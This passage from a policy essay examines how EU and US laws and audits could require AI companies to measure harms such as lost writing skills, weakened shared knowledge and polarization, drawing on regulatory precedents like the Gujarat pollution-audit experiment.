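The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include some systems in education and medicine. These rules require suppliers to monitor how their products perform after sale. A supplier of colonoscopy software would have to record how well the software detects growths, but not test how well doctors detect them when it is off. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

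### California and the White House accord

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

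The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Polarization, damage to shared knowledge and a slow decline in writing skills involve no such incident and destroy no property, so they fall outside the definition however severe they become.

The newest commitments are federal and voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies must choose auditors before knowing exactly what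 the auditors will check.

| | Lost skills | Shared knowledge | Polarization | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Not named | Partly | Partly | Auditors paid by the platform; the Commission | 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | If the developer identifies it as systemic | If the developer identifies it as systemic | Partly, as manipulation | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
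| Senate Bill 53 | No | No | No | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Auditors hired by the company | None, since it is voluntary |

Adding a harm to one of these lists might lead developers to pay it more attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents that seven leading developers published from 2022 to 2025 and found far less about lost skills and addiction than about risks such as discrimination or cyberattacks. One reason they suggest is that companies prioritize risks that the law already covers.

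American legislators have less freedom to add polarization to the risks that companies must assess or disclose. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on free-speech grounds. One would have made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the other would have made online businesses assess whether they expose children to harmful content. A duty to test students' writing would probably be safer from such challenges, because companies wouldn't have to give their opinion of anyone's speech.

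### Ordering the missing measurements

Access to data helps only if the data exist. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide internal data, but the platform can object that it doesn't have them. A chatbot company could truthfully make the same objection if asked for data on how skilled its users are without the chatbot.

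The law can also require a company to produce new evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency can order chemical manufacturers to test their products, and the Food and Drug Administration can require drug companies to carry out further studies after approval. Liability discourages companies from looking for harm, and a similar power over AI would let regulators require them to look.

To measure lost skills, a regulator could order a company to run a study like the one Fan proposes, which links users' conversations to tests taken without AI. Suppose the company invites 50,000 users and 10% agree. A random half of these 5,000 people get hints by default, and the rest get full answers. If half of each group drops out within a year, 1,250 people remain in each. By the earlier rule of thumb, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. But the people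 who drop out may be the ones whose writing declined most, so the company should also have to publish how their first test scores compared with those of the people who stayed.

To help measure the loss of shared knowledge, a developer could record how often its chatbot solves a problem that has no public answer yet. These solutions would once have been the most valuable ones on Stack Overflow. The count would give researchers an upper limit on how many of them users would otherwise have posted. The developer could also record how often users visit the websites that the chatbot's answers rely on.

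For polarization, the most valuable record might be a log of when and where the company switched on each feature. Companies often release features to some users before others, so researchers could use the log to compare people who had a feature with people who did not yet have it, even if nobody planned the release as research. A regulator could go further and order a town-level trial like the one described earlier. The company could also save its chatbot's answers to a fixed set of political questions, asked from accounts with different histories, so that researchers could see whether the slant was growing.

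Records of conversations with chatbots can include medical problems and family secrets, so researchers should work with them on secure computers and never receive names. The results could also help people sue the company, so independent researchers should run the study, as with the refundable deposits. Legislators could instead bar plaintiffs from using the results, but then people with a good case would lose their best evidence.

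### Paperwork without change

Critics of process duties argue that companies will produce documents and otherwise carry on as before. Coglianese and Nash likewise ask whether managers respond with real changes or with plans that only look good on paper.

The first published European risk assessments support the critics. In 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups reviewed them and complained that they contained too little data to show whether the platforms' safety measures worked. It also found that they concentrated on what users post and neglected the platforms' design. Advocacy groups are not neutral, but in July 2025 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about the online marketplace Temu. It found that Temu's assessment relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials who posed as shoppers had found that customers were very likely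 to come across illegal products on Temu.

The Temu case also shows how a regulator can challenge a bad risk assessment. The Commission could compare Temu's assessment with the products its own shoppers had found. It would struggle to check an assessment claiming that a chatbot had little effect on critical thinking, unless somebody had tested the users.

Audits often fail because the company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues reported in 2013. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

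For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The Digital Services Act partly protects against this conflict of interest. For example, an auditor can't check the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors instead, as in Gujarat. A second team could also check skills tests by retesting some of the same users, but repeating the measurements would not work for an assessment that contains only opinions.

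Better checking can also make a company look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. If AI companies reported more harm in the first year of proper audits, their products might not have become more harmful.

A badly drafted process duty can make violations hard to prove, even though easy proof should be the main strength of such duties. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. A missing audit did not prove a violation, because the law applied only to tools that played a large enough part in hiring decisions, and employers judged for themselves whether theirs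 did. Requiring every employer to state whether it used such a tool would have closed this gap.

### Small firms and stretched regulators

Much of the cost of a process duty is the same for large and small companies. If assessments, records and an audit cost $500,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $5 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $500 million. Faivre and Cen argue that AI-specific rules may force a small firm to hire a compliance team, whereas it already knows how to pay taxes.

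Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million users. These limits leave gaps because a small company can sell an essay-writing tool to every school in a city. The regulator could instead run one study for many small products and divide the cost among the companies. Fifty companies sharing a $2 million study would pay $40,000 each.

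The regulator also needs skilled staff. Checking that a report exists is easy, but judging whether a developer tested the right thing requires somebody who could have designed the test. Faivre and Cen point out that governments struggle to compete with private companies for such people. Without them, a regulator can miss possible violations, as New York's experience shows. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies under the hiring law and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

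A fee on the industry could pay for more staff. The EU already charges the largest platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. But because the cap is a share of net income, an AI company that made a loss would pay nothing, however many people used its products.
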